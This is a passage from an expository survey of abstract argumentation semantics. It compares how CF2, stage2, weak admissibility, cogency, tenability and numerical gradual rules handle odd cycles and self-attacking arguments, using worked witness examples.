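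Dvořák and Gaggl point out that any rule built with the scheme satisfies directionality if it always gives an extension, because the choice in a component depends only on the components before it. Such a rule therefore also satisfies non-interference and crash resistance. CF2 extensions contain the grounded extension, so they never leave out an unattacked argument, whereas stage extensions can.

Every stable extension is also a CF2 extension. An argument that is outside a stable extension and survives the deletions from earlier components must have an accepted attacker in its own component, so we could not have added it to the arguments chosen there. CF2 can give further extensions even when a stable one exists, such as {a} in the museum tie.

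Gaggl and Woltran write that under CF2, attacks from self-defeating arguments do not affect which other arguments we accept. This is true in the test graphs but not in general. Suppose someone again says that nothing said in this meeting can be believed (s). A written report shows that statements at these meetings have proved accurate (a), so a attacks s. Tom says at the meeting that the report is about a different team (b), so b attacks a, and s attacks both b and itself.

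These three arguments form a ring, and so a single component, which makes the CF2 extensions {a} and {b}. Without s, nothing attacks b, and the only extension is {b}. The report therefore appears in an extension only because the incoherent remark puts it in the same component as Tom's objection. Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, consider a variant of CF2 that deletes all self-attackers at the start, which gives {b} here.

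For similar reasons, we cannot safely simplify a graph before applying CF2. Gaggl and Woltran prove that no attack is redundant under CF2. Any attack, even one between two self-attackers, can change the result once suitable arguments are added to the graph. None of the other prominent semantics they consider has this property.

### The ring of six

The best-known objection to CF2 concerns an even cycle. Suppose witness 1 accuses witness 2, 2 accuses 3, and so on until 6 accuses 1. The stable and preferred extensions are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. CF2 also allows {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}, because each pair is conflict-free and adding any other witness would create a conflict.

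In a ring of six witnesses, if we believe witnesses 1 and 4, we disbelieve 2 and 5. Witnesses 3 and 6 then each have only a discredited accuser, but we cannot believe them because they accuse 4 and 1. Cramer and van der Torre call this reading "doubly paradoxical". In a ring of three, we have to leave out one witness whose only accuser is discredited, but in a ring of six we could have avoided this.

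We can work out exactly when this happens by going round a ring from one accepted argument to the next. The two must be two or three attacks apart, because they would conflict if they were one apart, and we could accept another argument between them if they were four or more apart. If they are two apart, we reject the argument between them, and if they are three apart, we reject the first argument between them and leave the second undecided.

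A ring of six can therefore be 2 + 2 + 2, with nothing undecided, or 3 + 3, with two undecided arguments. A ring of four can only be 2 + 2, which leaves nothing undecided. The smallest odd ring with more than one possible pattern is the ring of nine, which can be 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 or 3 + 3 + 3. CF2 allows all these patterns.

The extra extensions can change the verdict on an argument outside the cycle. Suppose that witnesses 1 and 2 both accuse Dan. Preferred semantics rejects Dan's testimony in both extensions, since each contains one of his accusers. Under CF2 we may instead believe 3 and 6, neither of whom accuses Dan, and then we believe him as well. With only four witnesses in the ring, CF2 would always reject him. Dvořák and Gaggl object that CF2 therefore falls short of the uniform treatment of cycles it was supposed to provide.

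Gaggl and Woltran suggested a repair, which Dvořák and Gaggl developed into a semantics called stage2. It follows the same procedure as CF2 but chooses a stage extension, a conflict-free set with maximal range, inside each component. In the ring of six, the range of {1, 3, 5} is the whole ring, but that of {1, 4} lacks witnesses 3 and 6, so stage2 excludes {1, 4}. In general, stage2 allows only the patterns that leave no argument undecided in an even ring and one undecided in an odd ring.

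On the four test graphs, stage2 gives the same extensions as CF2. Every stage2 extension is a CF2 extension, and every stable extension is a stage2 extension. Dvořák and Gaggl prove that stage2 agrees with stable and preferred semantics whenever those two agree, as they do in every finite graph without odd cycles. CF2 lacks this property, as the ring of six shows.

Even under stage2, the length of a ring can matter. If two neighbours in the ring accuse Dan, stage2 rejects his testimony when the ring has four or six members, but accepts it in at least one extension when the ring has three or five. This is hard to avoid. Any conflict-free choice from an odd ring leaves out some pair of neighbours, and if we treat all the members alike, we must sometimes leave out the two who accuse Dan. In an even ring, we can choose exactly one member of every such pair. When only one member of the ring accuses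 Dan, his testimony is credulously but not sceptically accepted at every length, under both CF2 and stage2.

Stage2 also takes more computation than CF2. Gaggl and Woltran show that we can quickly check whether a given set is a CF2 extension. Deciding whether an argument is in at least one CF2 extension is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is in all of them is coNP-complete. Dvořák and Gaggl place the corresponding problems for stage2 one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, at the same level as deciding whether preferred and stable semantics agree.

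Cramer and van der Torre show that stage2 can still leave out an argument whose attackers we have not accepted, even when neither the argument nor its attackers belong to an odd cycle. They designed another rule, SCF2, to prevent this.

### Gabbay's objections and loop-breaking

The logician Dov Gabbay agrees that odd cycles need a new treatment but thinks CF2 lacks a good justification. In *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* (2012), he calls the use of maximal conflict-free sets "somewhat arbitrary, a device which is just technically successful". He argues that conflict-freeness is a neutral notion, whereas Dung's theory is about who attacks whom.

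Gabbay compares CF2 to a judge who hears three parties attacking one another in a ring and says that we may accept any one of them. Anyone could see that from the shape of the dispute. We expect a judge to decide, perhaps by finding that one of the arguments is not serious.

His alternative is to break each cycle by rejecting some of its members and then working out what follows. He formulates this with equations in which every argument has a value between 0 and 1, and sets the values of the rejected arguments to 0. He also proves that we can do without the equations by adding a new, unattacked argument against each member we want to reject and evaluating the enlarged graph by Dung's rules. Each added argument has the same effect as the camera recording that discredits Anna.

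In the three-cycle with a target, rejecting one of the three accusers gives {a, d}, {b} or {c, d}. These are also the CF2 extensions. In the ring of six, rejecting any one witness gives {1, 3, 5} or {2, 4, 6}, and the pairs never appear.

The result depends on which members we may reject. Gabbay considers several policies:

- We reject as few arguments as possible.
- We reject any set that breaks all the cycles and from which we could not leave out a member.
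- We reject everything outside a maximal conflict-free set, which he proves is equivalent to CF2.
- We reject one argument at a time until no cycle is left.

In each case we begin with cycles that no outside argument attacks. We count a cycle as broken if rejecting the chosen arguments forces us to reject one of its members.

Rejecting as few arguments as possible can rule out a reasonable verdict. Suppose four witnesses accuse one another in a ring, with w accusing x, x accusing y, y accusing z and z accusing w. Greta (g) and w also accuse each other. All the cycles are even, and the stable extensions are {w, y} and {x, z, g}. Both cycles pass through w, so rejecting w alone breaks them and gives {x, z, g}. Rejecting y alone gives the same result. We can obtain {w, y} only by rejecting two arguments, such as x and g, which this policy forbids. The second policy allows it, since rejecting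 only x or only g would leave one of the cycles unbroken.

Rejecting one argument at a time is the simplest policy, and Gabbay says that it gives the same extensions as the second. He connects it with a principle about the order of events from his work with Michael Abraham and Uri Schild on Talmudic logic. If we know which argument came last and closed an odd cycle, we reject that one. If Carla spoke last of the three, we would reject her accusation and believe Anna and Dan. This gives a single decision, but speaking last is a poor reason to disbelieve a witness.

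Without such extra information, breaking the cycle leaves us with the same three options as CF2, because the ring is symmetric and a judge who looks only at the attacks has no basis for choosing among them. Gabbay's comparison is better understood as an argument for giving the judge more information than the attack graph contains.

His other main objection, which he credits to Martin Caminada, concerns joint attacks. Suppose we have enough money to buy any two of three items. Buying two rules out buying the third, but neither purchase does so alone. We can express these joint attacks in an ordinary graph by placing auxiliary arguments between the items. The items then do not attack one another directly, so the set of all three is conflict-free. It is also maximal, so under CF2 we may buy all three.

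Loop-breaking lets us buy only two items. So does stage2, because the whole graph is a single component with stable extensions, and stage2 then allows only those extensions, each of which contains two items. The shopping example and the ring of six are therefore good reasons to prefer stage2 to CF2, but not reasons to reject working through the components in order.

### Infinite graphs

The procedure also assumes that we eventually finish dividing the graph. In an infinite graph, every deletion may split off one more argument and leave an infinite component, so we never reach a final choice. In *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) study two remedies. One continues the procedure beyond infinitely many steps, and the other divides the graph only once, at the start.

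If each argument has finitely many attackers, dividing the graph only once guarantees an extension and preserves directionality. It is still not known whether CF2 with the longer procedure does either. If arguments may have infinitely many attackers, directionality can fail under both remedies. The single division also changes some results in finite graphs. In the dispute with the camera recording, for example, it allows us to believe Carla.

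### Accepting arguments without a defence

Like stage semantics, CF2 accepts arguments whose attackers we have not answered, which is easier to justify for plans than for testimony. Gaggl and Woltran warn that defence can also be crucial when we build arguments from logical rules. CF2 does handle the dispute about the car with one free seat. The two arguments that infer that someone is not coming attack each other and form an early component, so we choose between them before considering who said they would come. Adding self-attackers further on makes no difference. But CF2 can accept a set of options that we cannot combine if the conflict among them is indirect, as in the shopping example.

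The treatment of targets is harder to defend. Under CF2, an argument we have not accepted can never count against an argument in a later component. This is convincing for Tom's estimate, since nobody can consistently accept the remark against it. CF2 applies the same reasoning to Dan when we choose to believe Carla. Ben accuses Dan, and nobody we believe has contradicted Ben, but we disregard his accusation only because we did not choose him.

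CF1 more cautiously leaves Dan undecided in that case, but it also leaves Tom's estimate undecided. Both rules depend only on whether we have accepted or rejected the attacker. They ignore the difference between Ben's accusation, which could be true, and the remark at the meeting, which undermines itself. Weak admissibility, a later proposal, is meant to require defence except against attackers that nobody could reasonably accept.

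## Can attacks from incoherent arguments be ignored?

CF2 accepts Tom's cost estimate (t) only because it does not require accepted arguments to be defended. Several narrower rules do require a defence, except against attackers that nobody could consistently uphold, such as the self-attacking remark that nothing said in the meeting can be believed (s). These rules use only the graph to decide which attackers to ignore. They all accept Tom's estimate, but they differ on Dan's testimony (d), whose accuser Ben belongs to a ring of three.

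### Cogency

In *Two approaches to the problems of self-attacking arguments and general odd-length cycles*, Bodanza and Tohmé (2009) compare two sets of arguments at a time, ignoring all arguments outside them. A set E is at least as cogent as a set D if E is admissible in the graph that contains only the members of E and D, that is, if E is conflict-free and attacks every member of D that attacks it. E is more cogent than D if E is at least as cogent as D but D is not at least as cogent as E. A set is cogent if no set is more cogent than it.

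Tom's estimate, t, passes this test. Its only attacker is s, and the set {s} cannot be at least as cogent as anything because it is not conflict-free.

*Tenability and Weak Semantics* (Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl, 2026) gives an easier way to find the cogent sets, taken from Lydia Blümel and Markus Ulbricht. A conflict-free set E is cogent if and only if it attacks every attacker that does not attack itself. If E does not attack some such attacker y, then {y} is more cogent than E. If there is no such y, no conflict-free set is more cogent than E. So we can delete all the self-attackers and look for admissible sets among the remaining arguments.

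None of the accusations in the ring among Anna (a), Ben (b) and Carla (c) attacks itself, so cogency gives the same result as admissibility. {b} is more cogent than {d}, {a} is more cogent than {b}, and so on round the ring. Only the empty set is cogent, and Dan's testimony stays undecided.

Bodanza and Tohmé later worked with Guillermo Simari on a weaker criterion, cyclic cogency. A set E meets it if, from every set D that is more cogent than E, a chain of sets leads back to E, with each set more cogent than the one before. For example, {c} is more cogent than {a, d}, but {b} is more cogent than {c}, and {a, d} is more cogent than {b}. The maximal cyclically cogent sets in this graph are {a, d}, {b} and {c, d}, which are also the CF2 extensions. Both criteria have equivalent games in which the players argue by putting forward rival sets.

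### Weak admissibility

Dung ended his 1995 paper by suggesting research on self-defeating arguments. Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*, took up the suggestion with a new definition of admissibility. They compare a self-attacking argument to a zombie because "it is there but can do no harm".

Their definition relies on the reduct of a set E, the graph that remains when we remove E and everything E attacks. If E is conflict-free, it is admissible in Dung's sense exactly if none of its attackers is left in the reduct. Weak admissibility lets attackers remain there if they cannot be upheld. A set E is weakly admissible if it meets two conditions:

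- E is conflict-free.
- No attacker of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of E's reduct.

The definition refers to itself, but the reduct of a non-empty set is always a smaller graph, so the recursion ends if the graph is finite. The empty set is always weakly admissible because it has no attackers. A weakly preferred extension is a weakly admissible set that is not contained in any larger weakly admissible set.

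For Tom's estimate, the recursion has only one step. To test {t}, we remove t. Since t attacks nothing, the reduct contains only s. The set {s} is not conflict-free, so no weakly admissible set contains s, and {t} is weakly admissible.

Dan's testimony takes longer:

1. To test {d}, we remove d. The reduct is the ring of three, and we need to know whether b belongs to a weakly admissible set of it.
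2. Every two members of the ring conflict, so the only candidate is {b}. We remove b and c, which leaves a.
3. Nothing attacks a in what is left, so {a} is weakly admissible there. Since a attacks b, {b} fails.
4. No weakly admissible set of the ring contains b, so {d} passes.

None of the accusers in the ring can be accepted along with Dan. If we test {a, d}, for instance, we remove a, b and d, which leaves c with no attackers, and c attacks a. The only weakly preferred extension is {d}, so we believe Dan and suspend judgement on all three accusers. In contrast, every CF2 extension contains one of the accusers.

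An attacker in the ring can no longer be ignored if something outside the ring makes it credible. When the camera recording (e) discredits Anna, the reduct of {d} contains the admissible set {b, e}. Dan then has to answer Ben's accusation, but he cannot.

The definition can break down on infinite graphs. In an endless sequence where each argument attacks all the earlier ones, the reduct of any single argument is a copy of the whole sequence. Each argument would then be acceptable exactly if none of the later ones were. But all the arguments are in the same position, so each would be acceptable exactly if it were not.

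### What weak admissibility gains

Baumann and colleagues prove that deleting all self-attackers does not change the weakly admissible sets. The proof is by induction on the number of arguments. A non-empty conflict-free set E contains no self-attackers, and its reduct is smaller than the original graph, so the induction hypothesis applies to the reduct. Deleting self-attackers therefore does not change which of E's attackers belong to weakly admissible sets of the reduct, and so does not change whether E is weakly admissible.

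CF2 lacks this property, which is why the incoherent remark could lead us to accept the written report on the reliability of statements at these meetings. Under weak admissibility, we can delete s, and only Tom's objection to the report remains.

It also restores the argument for the nine o'clock train. Once we delete Smith's and Jones's confessions that they are unreliable, whichever weather report we accept defeats the contrived argument against the timetable, so every weakly preferred extension contains the argument for the train.

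The rule's result depends on the length of the ring. If a fourth witness joins, Ben and the witness opposite him form an admissible pair, so we can no longer ignore him. One of the two weakly preferred extensions now contains Dan's testimony and the other rejects it. His testimony therefore drops from sceptically to only credulously accepted, whereas under preferred semantics the fourth witness improves its status.

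Weakly preferred semantics gives a better result in the dispute about whether the shop is open. Dan and Greta contradict each other, and Ben accuses Dan. With a ring of three, Ben's accusation is ignored, so there are two weakly preferred extensions, one containing only Dan's testimony and the other only Greta's. With a ring of four there are three extensions, some with Dan's testimony and some with Greta's. In both cases, neither testimony is in every extension, which is what Baroni and Giacomin wanted.

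Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, proves that every cogent set is weakly admissible. Suppose a cogent set E were not. Then some weakly admissible set D of its reduct would attack E. The reduct leaves out everything E attacks, so E would not attack D, and D would be more cogent than E, which contradicts the assumption that E is cogent. The converse fails in Dan's testimony, where {d} is weakly admissible and as large as possible but not cogent.

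### Acceptance without an answer

Bodanza's other counterexample is a chain of attacks. In the phone bill dispute, a (the clinic mixed up the files) attacks b (Mary has a speech disorder), and b attacks c (her bill is large). The set {c} is weakly admissible even though it leaves out a. Its reduct still contains a, which defeats b, so b cannot be upheld there. But {c} is not cogent, because b attacks c and c does not attack b.

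This is mostly harmless because the largest weakly admissible set is {a, c}, which contains the defence. In Dan's case, however, no larger set contains a defence. If someone asks why Ben's accusation does not count against Dan, we can only answer that Ben's position would collapse if he tried to defend it, because there is no accepted argument against Ben.

One would at least expect a semantics to ignore attacks only from arguments that it never accepts. Dauphin (2020), in *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics*, calls this principle semi-qualified admissibility. If an argument in one extension is attacked by an argument in another, the first extension must attack that attacker. Weakly preferred semantics violates this principle.

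To see how, suppose Dan says that the camera recording is a fake, so d attacks e. The recording still attacks Anna's testimony, Anna, Ben and Carla still accuse one another in a ring, and Ben still accuses Dan. Under Dung's rules, the only preferred extension is {b, e}, which is also stable, so we believe the recording and Ben and reject everyone else.

Weak admissibility adds {d} as a rival extension. Accepting Dan removes the recording, which puts Ben back in a ring of three. Dan therefore does not have to answer Ben, even though the other extension contains Ben's testimony and decides the status of every argument. This is defensible because Dan's position is internally coherent. If the recording is a fake, nothing has broken the ring. But it also lets a participant escape an accusation by attacking whatever makes the accuser credible, even if the accuser has a good reply.

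The same graph shows that there may be no single cautious verdict. Baumann and colleagues weaken defence to match their definition of admissibility. A set E weakly defends a set X if, for each attacker of X, either E attacks the attacker, or the attacker is outside E and belongs to no weakly admissible set of E's reduct, while X is part of some weakly admissible set of the whole graph. A weakly grounded extension is minimal among the weakly admissible sets that weakly defend no proper superset of themselves. Every weakly grounded extension includes Dung's grounded extension, but a graph can have several weakly grounded extensions. The dispute about the recording has two, {b, e} and {d}, although its Dung grounded extension is empty.

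Dauphin and colleagues introduce two variants of weak admissibility, called qualified and semi-qualified semantics, and compare them, principle by principle, with the original.

### Tenability

Admissibility and its weaker variants require one set of arguments that deals with every serious attack at once. Andrews and colleagues instead call a claim tenable if someone could maintain it in a debate, where the right reply may depend on what the opponent says.

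Their main example is a crime that Miss Scarlett may have committed:

- Miss Scarlett says that she was not at the scene (a).
- Colonel Mustard says that he saw her leave by the west exit (b₁).
- Mr. Green says that he saw her leave by the east exit (b₂).
- Mrs. White says that Mustard and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening (c₁).
- Professor Plum says that Green and White were with him in the study all evening (c₂).

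Mustard and Green both attack Miss Scarlett's claim, but they also contradict each other. White's testimony discredits Mustard, and Plum's discredits Green, but White and Plum cannot both be right, so Miss Scarlett can answer either accuser but not both without contradicting herself.

Under Dung's rules she loses, because each of the two preferred extensions, {b₁, c₂} and {b₂, c₁}, contains one of her accusers. Cogency and weak admissibility do not help, because nobody in this dispute is incoherent. Andrews and colleagues think the usual requirement that her defence cover both accusations together is unfair to her, since no single opponent could consistently accuse her of leaving by both exits. They describe this as a contest between a master, who must give one consistent account, and an ignoramus, who may switch between incompatible objections.

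A set A is statically tenable if the proponent has a reply to every consistent attack. Formally, for every finite conflict-free set B, there must be a conflict-free set C that contains A and attacks every member of B that attacks C. Four conflict-free sets attack Miss Scarlett's claim. She can answer {b₁} and {b₁, c₂} by adding White's testimony, and {b₂} and {b₂, c₁} by adding Plum's.

This test covers only one exchange, and a reply that works at first may cause trouble later. Strong tenability therefore uses a longer game:

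1. The proponent opens with the claims she wants to maintain.
2. The players take turns adding arguments to their own positions, and neither can withdraw anything.
3. Each player's accumulated arguments must remain conflict-free.
4. After her turn, the proponent must have attacked every argument in the opponent's position that attacks hers.
5. After his turn, the opponent must have at least one argument that attacks her position and that she has not attacked.

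A player who cannot move loses, and the proponent wins if the game never ends. The opening claims are strongly tenable if the proponent can win no matter how the opponent plays.

Under ordinary tenability, the opponent must also attack every argument of the proponent's that attacks one of his own. In the strong game, he can make an accusation, see it refuted and move on to another. Andrews and colleagues consider this bad faith and would let the proponent disregard any accusation that the opponent does not defend. They compare the strong game to a master arguing with a novice and the ordinary game to a master arguing with another master.

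An example modelled on one of theirs shows the difference. Suppose now that Mustard says only that he saw Miss Scarlett at the scene. Green says he saw her leave by the east exit, and Mrs. Peacock says she saw her leave by the west exit. White says Mustard and Green were with her all evening. Plum says Mustard and Peacock were with him all evening.

The opponent starts with Mustard's testimony. If Miss Scarlett answers with White's, he adds Peacock's, which only Plum can discredit. But Plum contradicts White, so she cannot answer. If she answers Mustard with Plum's testimony instead, he adds Green's, and again she cannot answer. So her claim is not strongly tenable, but it is still statically tenable, because if she hears the whole accusation at once, she can pick the right witness.

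Under the ordinary rules, the opponent cannot bring in Peacock until he has defended Mustard against White. Only Plum contradicts White, but Plum also discredits Mustard, so the opponent has no legal move and Miss Scarlett wins. No other opening helps him, so her claim is tenable.

Every strongly tenable set is tenable, and every tenable set is statically tenable. Admissible and cogent sets are strongly tenable. Every subset of a tenable set is also tenable, because someone who has committed to fewer arguments can still make the same additions later.

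Andrews and colleagues prove that limiting players to one new argument per turn makes no difference to strong tenability. The limit can change the result under the ordinary rules, where an opponent may need to introduce two attacks together. If he introduces only one, he may have to use his next turn to defend it and never introduce the other.

### Tom and Dan in the game

Tom's estimate is strongly tenable. Only s attacks it, and the opponent cannot use s because his position would not be conflict-free.

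Dan's testimony is also strongly tenable. The opponent must start with Ben's testimony, since only Ben accuses Dan. The proponent adds Anna's testimony, which attacks Ben's. The opponent can't answer with Carla's testimony against Anna, because he has already committed himself to Ben's, and Ben calls Carla a liar. He has no other move, so the proponent wins.

None of the three accusers' testimonies is even statically tenable. If the proponent starts with Anna's testimony, the opponent cites Carla's. Only Ben's testimony attacks Carla's, and Anna's attacks Ben's. The same problem arises if the proponent starts with Ben's or Carla's. So the largest tenable set is {d}, as under weak admissibility.

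Dan wins in a slightly odd way, though. His defender relies on Anna's testimony, which she could not have maintained if she had opened with it. It is safe only because the opponent has sided with Ben. Similarly, Miss Scarlett's defender vouches for White against one opponent and for Plum against another, although White and Plum cannot both be right.

Ignoring attacks from incoherent arguments is reasonable if the opponent has the burden of proof. Andrews and colleagues say they want to model an argument's plausibility, not its provability, and they mention legal disputes as a possible use. A judge might conclude that no accusation against Miss Scarlett is beyond challenge, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she is innocent. If we believe White, nothing discredits Green, and if we believe Plum, nothing discredits Mustard.

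Weak admissibility and tenability can also give different results for a ring of three. Suppose that Anna and Ben both accuse Dan. Weak admissibility still ignores the whole ring and accepts Dan's testimony, because neither accuser could survive in the rest of the dispute. Tenability requires Dan's side to have a consistent answer to each accuser. When the opponent cites Ben in the tenability game, the proponent cannot reply with Anna's testimony because it attacks Dan too, so Dan's testimony is not even statically tenable.

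### Ignoring attackers that are undecided

A simpler idea is to stop undecided arguments from making their targets undecided. Dondio and Longo (2021), in *Weakly Complete Semantics Based on Undecidedness Blocking*, do this by changing the rules for labels:

- An accepted argument has no accepted attacker.
- A rejected argument has at least one accepted attacker.
- An undecided argument has at least one undecided attacker and no accepted one.

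Dung's complete extensions require an accepted argument to have only rejected attackers. Here, if an argument's attackers are undecided, we can either accept it or leave it undecided.

The choice does not let us accept any member of an odd ring. If we accept Anna's testimony, we must reject Ben's. Only Ben's testimony attacks Carla's, so we must then accept hers, but it attacks Anna's. All three are therefore undecided, and we may accept Dan's testimony or leave it undecided. The same goes for Tom's estimate.

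An earlier paper on this approach, *Beyond reasonable doubt*, confines the undecided label to the strongly connected component where it arises. It compares this restriction to the standard of proof in criminal trials and to giving someone the benefit of the doubt.

This lets us leave many attackers unanswered even though they are not incoherent. Suppose that two witnesses accuse a defendant but contradict each other, and nobody else testifies. We can leave both accusations undecided and accept that the defendant is innocent. Under cogency, weak admissibility and all three kinds of tenability, we cannot accept this conclusion, because either accusation could stand on its own and the defendant has no answer to it.

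Undecidedness blocking leads to acquittal in a criminal trial, which may be right. The dispute about the man next door has the same graph, but there undecidedness blocking lets us ignore both neighbours' reports that he has moved and believe the old directory. Those reports are recent and disagree only about where he went, so they are surely better evidence than the directory.

*Non-Admissibility in Abstract Argumentation* (Dvořák, Rienstra and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches and proposes a stricter form of undecidedness blocking that behaves in some ways like weak admissibility.

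The table lists the largest sets that each rule accepts on the four test graphs.

| Graph | Cogency | Cyclic cogency | Weak admissibility | Tenability (all three kinds) | Undecidedness blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual rebuttal | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} |
| 2. Three-cycle with a target | only the empty set | {a, d}, {b} and {c, d} | {d} | {d} | {d} |
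| 3. Self-attacker with a target | {t} | {t} | {t} | {t} | {t} |
| 4. Tie with an added self-attacker | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} |

None of these rules lets the incoherent remark break the tie between the museum's sign and its website.

### Arguments built from assumptions

Deleting self-attackers is safe for weak admissibility in a plain attack graph, but it can be unsafe when claims also support one another. Assumption-based argumentation starts from assumptions and rules, and a set of assumptions attacks an assumption if the rules derive that assumption's contrary from the set. Blümel, König and Ulbricht (2024) extended weak admissibility to the restricted case in which no rule derives an assumption. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger, 2025) dropped that restriction.

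In the general case, an acceptable set must contain every assumption that follows from it. In one example, two unattacked assumptions together imply a third, which can never be accepted because it attacks itself. We can therefore accept either of the first two alone but not both. If we deleted the third before evaluating the rest, we would lose the information that the first two are incompatible, and nothing would stop us from accepting them together.

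Berthold and colleagues show that the reduct still has one useful property. If we accept a weakly admissible set and then find another in its reduct, we can combine them into a larger weakly admissible set. We can therefore still evaluate a dispute in stages, but we cannot begin by removing the incoherent assumptions.

### Is the attacker really incoherent?

Weak admissibility, tenability and undecidedness blocking all let us accept Dan's testimony for much the same reason as Tom's estimate. But Ben may be telling the truth, unlike the person who made the remark about the meeting. Only simple cogency treats the two cases differently, accepting Tom's estimate but leaving Dan's testimony undecided. That seems the better result for testimony, and it requires little more than deleting the self-attackers and applying Dung's rules.

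Ignoring only self-attackers will not always be right, because a longer ring of attacks can be just as incoherent. An example is a ring of three sentences, each of which says only that the next one is false. Cogency still requires an answer to any attack from such a ring, but weak admissibility does not.

Ignoring self-attackers can also be a mistake. Suppose a witness says that he is unreliable and also tells us when the last bus leaves. His graph is the same as Tom's, so every rule in the table lets us accept what he says about the bus, as if he had never mentioned his unreliability. Pollock would have us suspend judgement, and most people would probably check the timetable. The witness cast doubt on his own word, whereas in Tom's case someone else made the incoherent remark, which should not count against Tom. Dung's graphs leave out who said what, so a rule that uses only the attacks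 has to treat the two cases alike.

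## What happens to cycles when arguments receive numerical scores?

The rules so far label each argument accepted, rejected or undecided. A gradual semantics instead gives each argument a number, usually between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for stronger arguments. Under the simplest gradual semantics, the length of a cycle doesn't affect the scores.

### The h-categoriser

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter introduced one of the most studied of these rules, the h-categoriser, in 2001:

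score of x = 1 / (1 + sum of the scores of x's attackers)

An unattacked argument scores 1. In the phone bill example, where a attacks b and b attacks c, a scores 1, b scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and c scores 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.667.

A cycle has no unattacked argument to start from, so we give every argument a score of 1 and repeatedly apply the formula to all of them. If each argument has one attacker, the scores go 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625, 0.615 and so on. They approach the positive solution of x = 1/(1 + x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, which is (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

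No other scores satisfy the formula in such a ring. If an attacker's score differs from 0.618, its target's score differs from 0.618 by at most 0.618 times as much. Any difference therefore shrinks with each attack, but it must return to its original size after one trip round the ring, so it must be zero. This holds for a ring of any length, including a single argument that attacks itself.

In the three-cycle with a target, Anna, Ben and Carla each score 0.618. So does Dan, since his only attacker is Ben. The self-attacking remark about the meeting and Tom's cost estimate also score 0.618 each. In the museum tie with an added self-attacker, the sign and the website still score 0.618 each, because the incoherent remark attacks neither. The remark scores 0.477 because it has two attackers, itself and the website.

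This gives Pollock the result he wanted for rings of witnesses. In the dispute about whether the shop is open, Greta scores 0.70 and Dan 0.43, whether Ben belongs to a ring of three witnesses or four. Greta scores higher in both cases because Dan has an extra accuser.

*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes variants of the rule. One of them, the max-based semantics, counts only the strongest attacker, so it gives the same 0.618 in a simple ring.

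### Should a self-attacking argument rank lowest?

It seems odd to give Tom's estimate the same score as a remark that undermines itself. Beuselinck, Delobelle and Vesic, in *On Restricting the Impact of Self-Attacking Arguments in Gradual Semantics*, trace this to Equivalence, a principle that almost all gradual semantics satisfy. Under this principle, two arguments with equally strong attackers must have equal scores. The remark is the only attacker of both itself and the estimate, so the two must have the same score.

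Under a rival principle, Self-Contradiction, every self-attacking argument must score lower than every argument that does not attack itself. No rule can satisfy both principles, because they require different results for the remark and the estimate. The choice between them depends on whether we regard a self-attack as one more attack or as a flaw in the argument.

In 2008, Paul-Amaury Matt and Francesca Toni proposed a scoring rule that treats it as a flaw. To score an argument x, a proponent chooses a set of arguments containing x, and an opponent chooses any set. The proponent's reward is:

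- 0 if the proponent's set is not conflict-free;
- 1 if it is conflict-free and the opponent's set does not attack it;
- ½ × (1 + f(m) − f(n)) otherwise, where the proponent's set makes m attacks on the opponent's, the opponent's makes n attacks in return, and f(n) = n/(n + 1).

Both players may choose their sets at random, with any probabilities. The score of x is the highest average reward the proponent can guarantee.

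A self-attacking argument always scores 0, since no conflict-free set contains it. But the opponent's set need not be conflict-free, so a self-attacker can still lower the score of an argument it attacks. Tom's estimate scores only ½ × (1 + 0 − ½) = 0.25, the same as it would against a coherent, unanswered objection. The rule also restores the difference between short even and odd cycles, as each side of a mutual rebuttal scores 0.5 and each accuser in a ring of three scores 0.25.

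Beuselinck and colleagues propose a simpler rule called nsa, for "no self-attack". It gives every self-attacker a score of 0 and applies the h-categoriser to the rest as if the self-attackers had been deleted. Tom's estimate then scores 1.

In one example, the h-categoriser gives two self-attackers 0.618 each, a higher score than it gives three arguments that do not attack themselves. Switching to nsa reverses the order of two of those three, as one rises from 0.398 to 0.477 and the other falls from 0.401 to 0.399.

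The new rule, Nsa, is also faster to compute. In tests on 2,160 random graphs, it took less than a second on average, even with 500 arguments. Matt and Toni's rule always reached the 15-minute time limit on graphs with more than 15 arguments.

Nsa violates several principles besides Equivalence, including the one that an attacker with a score of 0 should have no effect. Under nsa, a self-attacker scores 0 even if all its attackers, including itself, score 0. Beuselinck and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy all the principles that nsa satisfies plus any other on their list. They continued this work in a journal article, *A Principle-based Account of Self-attacking Arguments in Gradual Semantics* (2023).

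The case for nsa and its limits are much the same as for simple cogency. For example, nsa gives a perfect score to the claim about the last bus made by the witness who calls himself unreliable.

### Equations with more than one solution

The h-categoriser gives each argument graph one set of scores. Gabbay, whose method of breaking cycles starts from equations, allows several. In his equational approach, every argument is a variable between 0 and 1, and its attackers determine its equation. He considers two main versions:

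- In the maximum version, an argument's value is 1 minus the highest value among its attackers.
- In the product version, we subtract each attacker's value from 1 and multiply the results.

In both versions, an unattacked argument has the value 1. Because the equations are continuous, there is always at least one solution.

The two versions agree when each argument has a single attacker. For a mutual rebuttal, both equations reduce to a + b = 1, which has infinitely many solutions, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). For a ring of three, substituting around the ring gives a = 1 − a, so every argument must have the value 0.5. In general, an odd ring has only this solution and an even ring has infinitely many, so the equations preserve the distinction between odd and even rings that the h-categoriser removes.

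The maximum version also reproduces Dung's complete extensions if we read 1 as accepted, 0 as rejected and any value in between as undecided. The equations then become the usual conditions for accepting and rejecting an argument.

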